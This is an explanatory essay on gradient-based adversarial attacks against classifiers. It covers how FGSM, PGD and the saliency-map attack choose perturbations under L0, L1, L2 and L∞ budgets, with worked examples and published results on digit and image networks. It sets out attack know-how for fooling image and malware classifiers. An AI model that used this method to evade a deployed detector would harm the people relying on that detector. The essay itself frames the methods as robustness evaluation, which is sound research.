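# Fixed-amplitude steps in gradient-based adversarial attacks and the choice of distance metric

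## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. In the standard case, an image classifier labels an altered photograph of a car as a cat, though a person still sees a car. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images that fooled neural networks, although NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks on spam filters to 2004. Researchers mostly make adversarial examples to test models, because if small deliberate changes greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, nobody should rely on it where an opponent controls the input.

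Most adversarial attacks use the model's gradients to decide which way to move each number in the input. Many then move every number they change by the same preset amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. Whether the total change counts as small depends on the distance metric, and the answer differs between a photograph and a list of a program's properties.

### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

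A classifier takes as input a vector x of n numbers, called its dimensions or features. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784 and each number is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. For a malware detector, each number may be 0 or 1 to indicate whether a program has some property. The classifier uses x and its trained weights θ to compute a probability for each class, then labels the input with the most probable class.

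The loss, L(θ, x, y), increases as the model's output fits the correct label y less well. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attack leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input:

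g = ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one component per input dimension. Component gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as the input value xᵢ rises. An attack adds a perturbation vector δ to the input, and if δ is small, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all dimensions. Raising xᵢ where gᵢ is positive and lowering it where gᵢ is negative therefore increases the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, can also compute this one with little computation, but it requires the model's weights. NIST calls attacking with this access the white-box setting, and says the main reason to study it is that it shows how a system performs against a worst-case adversary.

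Adding a perturbation δ to an input x gives the altered input x′ = x + δ. It is an adversarial example if the classifier labels x correctly but gives x′ a different label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label t, usually by lowering the loss for t. In both cases x′ must satisfy the box constraint, which keeps every feature within its valid range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel.

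### Four measures of size

Nothing so far keeps δ small, and without a limit the exercise is trivial, since a tester could simply replace the picture of a car with a picture of a cat. Nearly all the literature sets the limit with one of four measures. Three of them come from a single formula, the p-norm, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

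‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Lp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 and the Euclidean length when p = 2. As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest absolute change, which is L∞. The fourth measure, L0, is the number of dimensions that changed. It is called a norm but isn't one, because doubling a perturbation leaves L0 the same when a norm would have to double.

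Suppose an input has ten dimensions, each between 0 and 1. One perturbation adds 0.1 to every dimension, while another adds 1 to only one dimension.

| Measure | What it computes | 0.1 on all ten dimensions | 1 on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed dimensions | 10 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32 | 1 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |

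The two perturbations are the same size under L1. Under L∞, the single change is ten times as large as the spread-out one, and under L0 it is a tenth as large. A limit of 0.1 on L∞ distance therefore allows only the spread-out perturbation, while a limit of one changed feature allows only the single change. Researchers call perturbations that alter nearly every dimension dense, and those that alter only a few sparse.

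The gap between a perturbation's L∞, L2 and L1 sizes widens with the number of dimensions. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a small image gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.1, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L1 size of 78.4.

Published distortion figures need care because papers use different conventions. Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as a root mean square, √(Σδᵢ²/n), which is the L2 length divided by √n. Their figure of 0.058 for one small network on 784-pixel digits is therefore an L2 length of about 1.6. Carlini and Wagner call L2 "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula does not divide by n. For colour images, they count a pixel as one change in L0 even if all three of its colour values change, whereas another author might count three. Figures also depend on the pixel scale, since one grey level out of 255 is about 0.004 on a 0-to-1 scale and 1 on the raw scale.

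### Amplitude, step size and budget

Three quantities are easy to confuse, partly because the best-known attack gives them all the same value. The amplitude is how much one input dimension changes in one step. The step size, α, is the length of the whole step. The budget, ε, is the largest total perturbation the tester allows, measured in the chosen metric.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

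δ = ε · sign(g)

A fixed-amplitude step changes every dimension with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, up or down. Its L∞ size is therefore ε, the largest the budget allows. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes ε as both the limit on the change in each dimension and the amount of that change.

The quantities come apart once an attack takes several steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

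xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Each step has amplitude α, and ε enters only through the projection. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so a dimension whose gradient changes sign goes up in some steps and down in others. The finished perturbation can therefore be uneven, even though the amplitude is fixed within each step. After five steps, for example, one pixel may have moved by 5α and its neighbour by α.

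When a step is not a sign step, its size can differ from its amplitude in each dimension. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), a step of Euclidean length 0.1 along it is (0.06, 0.08). A sign step of size 0.1 would be (0.1, 0.1).

Two attacks with the same limit on the change to each pixel can still change an input by different amounts overall. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares FGSM with an attack that divides the gradient by its largest component and multiplies by ε. Neither attack moves any pixel by more than ε. But for a gradient of (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the input by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), while the rescaled gradient moves it by (0.1, −0.05, 0.025, 0.0125). To a first approximation, FGSM raises the loss by 0.75 and the rescaled gradient raises it by 0.53. In the paper's experiments,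 an undefended network lost 0.232 of its accuracy under FGSM and only 0.055 under the rescaled gradient at the same ε. These were small networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, so the exact ratio means little for other settings. Still, a report that gives only "L∞, ε = 0.1" omits how much of the allowed change the attack uses, which can affect the measured drop in accuracy.

### Estimating sensitivity, then selecting a perturbation

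*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) separates two decisions that a formula like FGSM's combines. In its framework, an attack first estimates how sensitive the model's output is to each input dimension, then uses those estimates to select a perturbation. If the new input does not yet have the label the attacker wants, the attack repeats both steps from that input. Carlini and Wagner broke the paper's defence in 2016, but the framework does not depend on it.

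The paper classifies two existing attacks by how they carry out these steps. FGSM estimates sensitivity with the gradient of the loss, which has one number per input dimension. The saliency-map attack, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), uses the derivative of every class output with respect to every input dimension, which gives a matrix. The attacks differ more in how they select the dimensions to change. FGSM changes all of them a little, while the saliency-map attack ranks them by how well they serve the attacker's goal and changes only a few.

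The distillation paper describes the amplitude of the perturbation as "a fixed parameter in both approaches". The sensitivity estimate determines which dimensions change and in which direction, but not by how much. In FGSM the amplitude is ε. In one of the saliency-map experiments on digits it was 1, the full range of a pixel, and a separate budget capped the share of pixels that the attack could alter. The amplitude and the budget in that experiment have different units, since the amplitude is a change in brightness and the budget limits a count of pixels.

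According to the paper, the type of input, such as images or malware, determines which method is better suited to finding an adversarial example with an acceptable perturbation. What is acceptable depends on the distance metric, and different problems call for different metrics. In the ten-dimensional example, if the ten numbers are brightnesses, adding 0.1 to each makes the picture a little lighter, and adding 1 to one of them turns a black pixel white. If they are yes-or-no properties of a program, adding 0.1 to each doesn't describe a possible program, because a program either has a property or doesn't, so each number can only change by 1.

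The remark is weak evidence. It is one short passage in a paper whose experiments used two image datasets, so the paper supports the half about malware only by reasoning. But later work backs that reasoning. NIST cites two studies of network-security and phishing data that both found that attacks designed for continuous inputs produce infeasible examples when the features have to satisfy constraints.

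The same passage appears to be wrong in saying that FGSM's small change to every dimension effectively minimises the Euclidean distance. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method under a limit on the largest change to any dimension, and Carlini and Wagner class it as an L∞ attack. A perturbation of amplitude ε on all n dimensions has Euclidean length ε√n. Unless all the gradient components are equal in magnitude, a shorter perturbation proportional to the gradient achieves the same first-order rise in loss. The error doesn't affect the point about fixed amplitude, but it would mislead a reader who relied on it to choose FGSM for an L2 test.

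### The smallest change, or the largest loss

Testers put the search for δ in one of two forms. One looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ within the box

Szegedy and colleagues began with this form, using L2 distance and a chosen target label. The problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target label. They searched for the smallest weight on size at which the resulting perturbation still produced the target label.

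The other form fixes the budget beforehand and looks for the most damage within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ within the box

Mądry and colleagues centred their work on maximising the loss over a general set of allowed perturbations, which replaced the norm limit, and then chose an L∞ ball as the set. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, calls attacks that maximise the loss within a fixed limit FixedBudget and attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation MinNorm. It describes the two families as opposite ends of a trade-off. FixedBudget attacks produce confident mistakes but large perturbations, while MinNorm attacks keep the perturbation small but produce inputs that the model only just gets wrong.

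The distances found by a minimum-norm attack can be used to calculate robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, at any budget ε. Suppose the smallest L∞ perturbations that change the model's labels for five test images are 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09, where 0 means that the model was wrong from the start. Robust accuracy is the share of these distances above ε, so it is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.02 and 40% at 0.035. A fixed-budget attack at 0.035 gives only the last figure. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) says that minimum-norm attacks give a more complete picture because the tester can choose the budget afterwards.

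In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that rankings of defences changed when they varied ε away from the reference value used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2. They also point out that measured distances are only estimates. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.04, the true minimum is 0.04 or less, and a weak attack gives distances that are too large. Tests with a fixed budget have the same problem, since an attack may fail because the model is strong or because the attack is weak.

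Fixed-amplitude steps fit the fixed-budget form better. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to an L∞ distance of 0.1 even if 0.02 would have been enough. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM's designers wanted speed rather than minimal perturbations. To find the smallest distance at which it succeeds, a tester has to run it at many values of ε.

### The order of an evaluator's choices

The distance metric and the perturbation budget have to be specified first, because a budget of 0.1 has no meaning without a metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, includes both the norm and the radius in its definition of robustness. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) argues that the norm has to fit the threat scenario, and adds that, to its authors' knowledge, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset.

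An attack step can move every dimension by the same amount, move each dimension in proportion to its gradient, or move a few dimensions a long way. These steps use up a given perturbation budget very differently, and each suits a different distance metric.

The amplitude and the number of steps have a sensible scale only once the budget ε is set. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) states them separately from the budget, with 100 steps of size ε/10 in its fixed-iteration attack. For an L∞ budget of 8/255, each step is less than one grey level. A hundred such steps in the same direction would move a pixel ten times as far as the budget permits, so the projection has to keep it within the limit from the eleventh step on.

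## How each distance metric determines its own gradient step

A small perturbation δ raises the loss by roughly g·δ, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all dimensions. The best single step is therefore the δ that maximizes g·δ while keeping ‖δ‖, measured in the chosen metric, within the budget ε. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) solved this problem for every p-norm in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. Their solution for L∞ is FGSM, and the other metrics give different steps.

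### The largest gain within each budget

L∞ is the easiest case because its limit applies to each dimension separately. Requiring the largest change to be at most ε is the same as requiring |δᵢ| ≤ ε in every dimension, and a change in one dimension uses up none of another's allowance. The tester can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. In dimension i, the product gᵢδᵢ can't exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. If gᵢ is zero, any change gives the same result, and the convention sign(0) = 0 leaves the dimension alone. Doing this in all n dimensions gives

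δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

This is FGSM. Its amplitude is fixed because every dimension has the same allowance, so even a dimension with a tiny gradient should use all of it.

Under L2, the dimensions share a single budget, so a change to one leaves less for the rest. The dot product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is largest when δ points the same way as g, so the best step is ε·g/‖g‖₂ and its gain is ε‖g‖₂.

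Under L1, a change of 0.01 uses the same amount of the budget ε in every dimension, and in dimension i it raises the loss by 0.01|gᵢ|. The best step therefore changes only the dimension with the largest |gᵢ|, moving it by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖∞. If several dimensions tie for the largest |gᵢ|, the tester can divide the budget among them in any proportions, according to a lemma in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019). CleverHans, a software library of attacks, computes its PGD steps from the same lemma.

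The general solution by Lyu and colleagues covers all three metrics. For a budget measured in the p-norm, it changes dimension i by

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / D)^(1/(p−1))

where D is the q-norm of the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and each change is proportional to its gradient. As p grows the exponent falls towards 0, which pulls all the changes towards the same size. As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and every change vanishes except the one with the largest gradient. Suppose one dimension's gradient is eight times another's. The best step moves the first dimension eight times as far as the second at p = 2, twice as far at p = 4 and equally far under L∞. Fixed amplitude is thus the limiting case of a rule that otherwise takes the size of each gradient into account.

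In each case, an attack of size ε raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the dual norm of the gradient g. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state this as a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The dual norm is the largest value of g·u over all vectors u whose size, measured in the norm that limits the perturbation, is at most 1. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) gives this definition and the inequality behind it, a·b ≤ ‖a‖_p‖b‖_q. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself.

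The lemma also explains why changing the metric can reverse which of two models is more sensitive to perturbations. Suppose that at some input one model has the gradient (4, 0, 0, 0) and another has (2, 2, 2, 2). Both gradients have a Euclidean length of 4, so the models are equally sensitive to small L2 perturbations. Under an L∞ budget, the second model's loss rises twice as fast, because its gradient has an L1 norm of 8 and the first model's has an L1 norm of 4. The order reverses under an L1 budget, where the first model's loss rises twice as fast.

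### A worked example in four dimensions

For the gradient g = (4, −3, 1, 0.5), a sign step of 0.1 is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). To first order, this step increases the objective by 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.85. It has an L2 length of 0.2 and an L1 length of 0.4.

The gradient has an L2 length of √26.25, or about 5.12, so the best step with an L2 length of 0.2 is roughly (0.156, −0.117, 0.039, 0.020). It gains about 1.02, but changes the first two dimensions by more than 0.1. If the limit is instead an L1 length of 0.4, the best step is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which gains 1.6.

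It would be a mistake to conclude that the L1 step is the strongest attack. In four dimensions, every perturbation with an L∞ size of at most 0.1 also has an L2 length of at most 0.2, and every perturbation of that L2 length has an L1 length of at most 0.4. Each budget contains the one before it, so its best gain can only be equal or larger. A fair comparison scales all three kinds of step to the same limit:

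| Limit | Gain from the sign step | Gain from a step along the gradient | Gain from changing one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ size 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| L2 length 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| L1 length 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.60 |

Each step performs best under the metric that determines it. The sign step performs worst under L1, and under L2 it is only slightly better than changing a single dimension.

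The example shows the size of the mistake that Papernot and colleagues made about FGSM and Euclidean distance in their 2015 distillation paper. A step along the gradient achieves the sign step's gain of 0.85 with a Euclidean length of 0.166, which is 17% shorter than the sign step's 0.2. The 2015 claim does hold in a narrower sense, because among perturbations with the same total absolute change (L1 length), the evenly spread one has the smallest Euclidean length. The sign step and the one-dimension step both have an L1 length of 0.4, but their Euclidean lengths are 0.2 and 0.4. This doesn't help in an L2 test, where the tester wants the most loss for a given Euclidean length.

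How much the mistake weakens the attack depends on the gradient. At equal Euclidean length, the sign step achieves ‖g‖₁/(√n‖g‖₂) of the best possible gain, which is 83% in the example. If the gradient's components were normally distributed around zero, this would be about 80% in a high-dimensional input. If one pixel out of 784 had nearly all the gradient and the others had tiny nonzero values, it would be about 4%. An L2 test with FGSM can therefore be slightly too weak or almost useless, and the tester can't tell which without looking at the gradient.

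Two papers print incorrect versions of these formulas. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) derive FGSM correctly for L∞ but give the L2 step as ε·g, without dividing by the gradient's length. With the example gradient and ε = 0.2, that step would have a length of about 1.02, five times the budget. The L1 formula in the paper by Lyu and colleagues leaves out the absolute values. For a gradient of (−4, 3, 1, 0.5), it would raise the second dimension, which would increase the loss by 3 per unit of budget, although lowering the first would increase it by 4.

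The steps so far ignore the box constraint, which hardly matters for the sign step. If a pixel is at 0.95 and its gradient is positive, it can rise by only 0.05, but this limit doesn't affect any other pixel. Clipping the step to the valid range therefore still gives the best L∞ step to first order. The constraint matters more for the L1 step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest making budgets comparable by multiplying the L∞ budget by n^(1/p), which gives the budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in the example. On a 784-pixel image, an L∞ budget of 0.1 becomes an L1 budget of 78.4. A single pixel can change by at most 1, so the step has to use many pixels.

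### The case for equal amplitude

The derivation shows that L∞ leads to a sign step, but not why one should choose L∞. Goodfellow and colleagues based their choice on the limited precision of each feature. Digital images often store eight bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. They argued that a classifier should not respond differently to an altered input if every element of the perturbation is smaller than the precision of the features. This argument sets the same limit for every pixel, however many pixels change.

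They then considered a linear model, which computes a score w·x from a weight vector w. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, and the largest increase within the L∞ limit comes from δ = ε · sign(w). If the weights have an average magnitude of m and the image has n pixels, the score rises by εmn, which appears as ε‖w‖₁ in lecture notes from MIT. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score rises by about 0.8 for a 784-pixel image and by 40 for one of 200 by 200 pixels.

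Random noise of the same amplitude changes the score far less than the sign step, because the noise's contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, while the sign step's all add up. In the 784-pixel example, if the weights are about equal in magnitude, the noise would typically move the score by only about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that deep networks behave enough like linear models for the same step to work on them. Many networks use components that are linear over much of their range, because these are easier to train. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They used a softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per class, and two maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

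| Model and test set | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Both networks misclassified most of the altered images with high confidence. These results explain why FGSM became popular, but they describe early models with no defence and are weak evidence about later ones. The two values of ε are also on different scales. MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, while preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 images a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 0.1 in the last row is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

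An ε of 0.25 is also about 64 grey levels, far too large for the precision argument to justify. A footnote in the paper argues instead that MNIST pixels mostly mean "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should be able to handle a range of width 0.5 around each value, and that people can still read the altered digits. That seems fair for digits, but it is an argument about legibility and wouldn't apply to photographs. The precision argument better fits the paper's best-known picture, in which an ε of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave to a photograph. That ε matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the network's input scale.

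In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) call the choice of L∞ reasonable but arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel by ε has the same L∞ size as changing every pixel by ε, though a person would find the second change much more noticeable. They use L2 in their experiments.

The sign step also stays the same when the gradient is multiplied by any positive number. This is useful with cross-entropy, because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. In logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, the size of the gradient with respect to the input is the size of the weight vector times 1 − P, where P is the probability of the correct label. When P goes from 0.9 to 0.9999, the gradient becomes a thousand times smaller. A step proportional to the gradient shrinks by the same factor, while the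 sign step doesn't change.

The normalised L2 step has this advantage too, since dividing by the gradient's length removes its scale. The sign step also removes differences in size between dimensions. Multiplying the raw gradient by a very large number and then clipping each change to the range from −ε to ε gives the FGSM perturbation.

A sign step can ignore the gradient's scale only while the computer can represent the gradient. Papernot and colleagues reported that their defence could shrink the gradients used by attacks by a factor of 10³⁰. The signs stay correct unless the shrunken values round to zero. In that case sign(0) = 0 and the attack doesn't change the input, which a tester could mistake for robustness.

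### How far the linear explanation holds

For logistic regression, the linear argument is exact. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let z = y(w·x + b), where b is a constant. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which falls as z rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers z the most. Since z is linear in the input, that perturbation is −yε · sign(w), which lowers z by exactly ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

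FGSM is not exact for all linear models. A softmax classifier with ten classes has ten weight vectors, and a single perturbation usually can't line up with all of them, so FGSM is usually an approximation even though every score is linear.

Tanay and Griffin object to the claim about dimension. The change that a sign step makes to the score grows with n, but so does the ordinary score w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio of the change to the score stays constant. They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many dimensions, and training a linear classifier at each size. To make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. These are root-mean-square changes of about 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the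 larger images weren't noticeably easier to attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a different result for deep networks. They agree that the growth isn't proportional to n, because standard initialization methods give a network smaller weights when it has more inputs. The average magnitude m falls as 1/√n, so εmn grows as √n. They proved this for a broad class of untrained networks, except those with residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 and trained a network at each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n after training. Training on PGD examples reduced the growth, and enough of this training eliminated it.

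The two findings are compatible because the ordinary score behaves differently in the two classifiers. In a new network, the weights have random signs, so the contributions of an ordinary image largely cancel and the score stays about the same size as the image grows. The contributions of a sign step don't cancel, so its effect grows relative to the ordinary score. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, the weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7, and the contributions of an ordinary digit also add up, so the ordinary score grows too. Whether high dimension makes a model more vulnerable therefore depends on the weights.

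The linear explanation also requires the gradient at the original image to stay a good approximation all the way to the altered one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, using networks made of ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. They drew one line from each test image to an FGSM example that the network misclassified, and another to the same image with random noise of equal size.

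The line along the FGSM direction crossed many regions, usually more than the random line did, whereas under the strict linear assumption it would have stayed within one. For normally trained networks on one of the two image datasets, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings per unit of distance was 1.36. The middle half of the images had ratios between 0.99 and 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images, the FGSM line had no more crossings per unit of distance than the random line.

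Counting regions isn't decisive, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the argument would hold with a reasonably constant gradient, even without strict linearity. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was above 250%, which they take as further evidence against the linear explanation.

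The 250% figure is a serious problem for treating FGSM as exact, but it doesn't show that the step goes in a bad direction. If the gradient kept its direction but grew to three and a half times its original size, it would differ from the original by 250%, and the step would raise the loss by more than predicted. An attack depends on whether the later gradients still agree with the step in most of the dimensions that most affect the loss, and an average error doesn't measure that.

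There is also evidence that first-order effects dominate when the budget is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used different methods to train many networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Vulnerability was almost a direct function of the average size of the gradient, regardless of the training method. If the attacks had depended mainly on curvature, gradients measured at the original images shouldn't have predicted the results of a multi-step attack so well. This result doesn't contradict Sotoudeh and Thakur's, because it concerns averages over a test set at a budget of little more than one grey level, whereas they followed individual lines to images that had changed label.

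In their boundary-tilting account, Tanay and Griffin question whether linearity causes adversarial examples at all. They built two classes of images, each 100 pixels square, with random noise on the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and separated the classes perfectly. Moving an image towards the other class in the gradient direction turned its right half grey and then the opposite colour, so its class would change for a person as well as for the classifier. The classifier had no adversarial examples, even though it was linear and had 10,000 input dimensions.

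Their alternative starts from the observation that real data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction of low variance without changing how it classifies real data, but the tilt brings the boundary very close to those data. In one of their calculations, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data, but a tiny step in the right direction now crosses the boundary. In their experiments, weak regularisation (little penalty on complicated solutions during training) produced such boundaries.

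Tanay and Griffin show convincingly that linearity isn't sufficient. Their case is weaker for deep networks, since their analysis covers only linear classifiers and they call their picture of a boundary lying close to the data a severe oversimplification. Their account and the one by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could both be partly true of the same network.

### Using the step without the explanation

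The step rule requires much weaker assumptions than the linear explanation does: only that the gradient exists and stays roughly the same along the step. Wherever the loss is differentiable, ε · sign(g) gives the largest first-order gain within an L∞ budget, whether the model is vulnerable because of a tilted boundary or for some other reason. Tanay and Griffin find their own adversarial examples by moving along ε·w/‖w‖₂, which follows from the same derivation applied to L2.

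The success of FGSM is therefore weaker evidence for linearity than Goodfellow and colleagues took it to be. A step that increases the loss can change the predicted label whether or not the loss surface is curved. They also found that rotating the input slightly towards the gradient reliably produced adversarial examples, so an attack can succeed without changing every pixel by the same amount. The error rates they measured remain valid even if the linear explanation is wrong, because each altered image that a model misclassified is an adversarial example for that model.

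In a deep network, the rule loses its guarantee at longer distances. With ε = 0.25, much of the step may lie where the original gradient no longer applies, and another point within the budget may have a higher loss. Taking several shorter sign steps, each with a new gradient, reduces this problem. A tester can also measure it by comparing the predicted gain, ε‖g‖₁, with the actual change in the loss. In the four-dimensional example, the predicted gain is 0.85. If the loss rose by only 0.2, the gradient had changed too much for a single step of that size, and the model's withstanding the attack would be weak evidence of its robustness.

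## Changing only a few dimensions by a fixed amount

A sign step changes nearly every dimension, so it is unsuitable when the tester limits how many may change. An attack under such a limit has to choose which dimensions to change and which way to move each one. The saliency-map attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2015 scores the dimensions and moves those with the highest scores by a fixed amount θ.

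### The saliency-map attack step by step

The attack begins with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class output Fⱼ with respect to every input dimension xᵢ. For ten classes and 784 pixels, that is 7,840 numbers. If the target class is t, the attack reduces them to two numbers per pixel:

aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ, and bᵢ = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over every class j except t

The score of pixel i is then

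Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the target's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. Few pixels do both on their own, so in the digit experiments the attack adds the a values and the b values of two pixels and scores the pair. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1 and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each scores 0 alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. Scoring pairs takes a lot of computation, because 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels.

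The attack takes its derivatives from the ten outputs just before the softmax, the function that turns them into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues did this because the softmax made the derivatives extreme. Using these outputs also lets bᵢ add information to the score. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if the attack used them instead, bᵢ would equal −aᵢ and the score would just be aᵢ².

The attack then adds θ to both pixels of the best pair. In the main experiments θ was +1, so every selected pixel went straight to 1, a change of 1 for a pixel at 0 and 0.4 for a pixel at 0.6. Papernot and colleagues chose +1 after finding that a smaller θ made the attack alter more pixels. Once a pixel reaches the end of its range, the attack removes it from the search, so it never reverses a choice.

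After changing each pair of pixels, the attack computes a new Jacobian. It stops when the network outputs the target label, when no pixels are left to search, or when it reaches the cap Υ on the share of pixels it may alter. With Υ at 14.5%, the cap works out to 56 rounds of two pixels, or 112 of the 784 pixels.

### Results on digits, and whether people could read them

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, using 30,000 MNIST digits. They tried to make LeNet classify each digit as each of the other nine, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones altered an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 pixels. Including failures, the average was 4.44%.

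Darkening pixels, with θ = −1, worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler factor may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so far fewer pixels can be darkened than brightened. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to produce and among the easiest to start from, while 8 was easy to produce and hard to start from, which is consistent with an attack that can only add ink.

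They also asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Participants | Recognised as a digit | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 unaltered digits | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits with less than 14.29% of pixels altered, θ = +1 | 184 | 95% | 90% |
| Digits with more than 14.29% altered, θ = +1 | the same 184 | – | 71% |
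| 5,355 digits with various values of θ | 203 | 96% | 95% |

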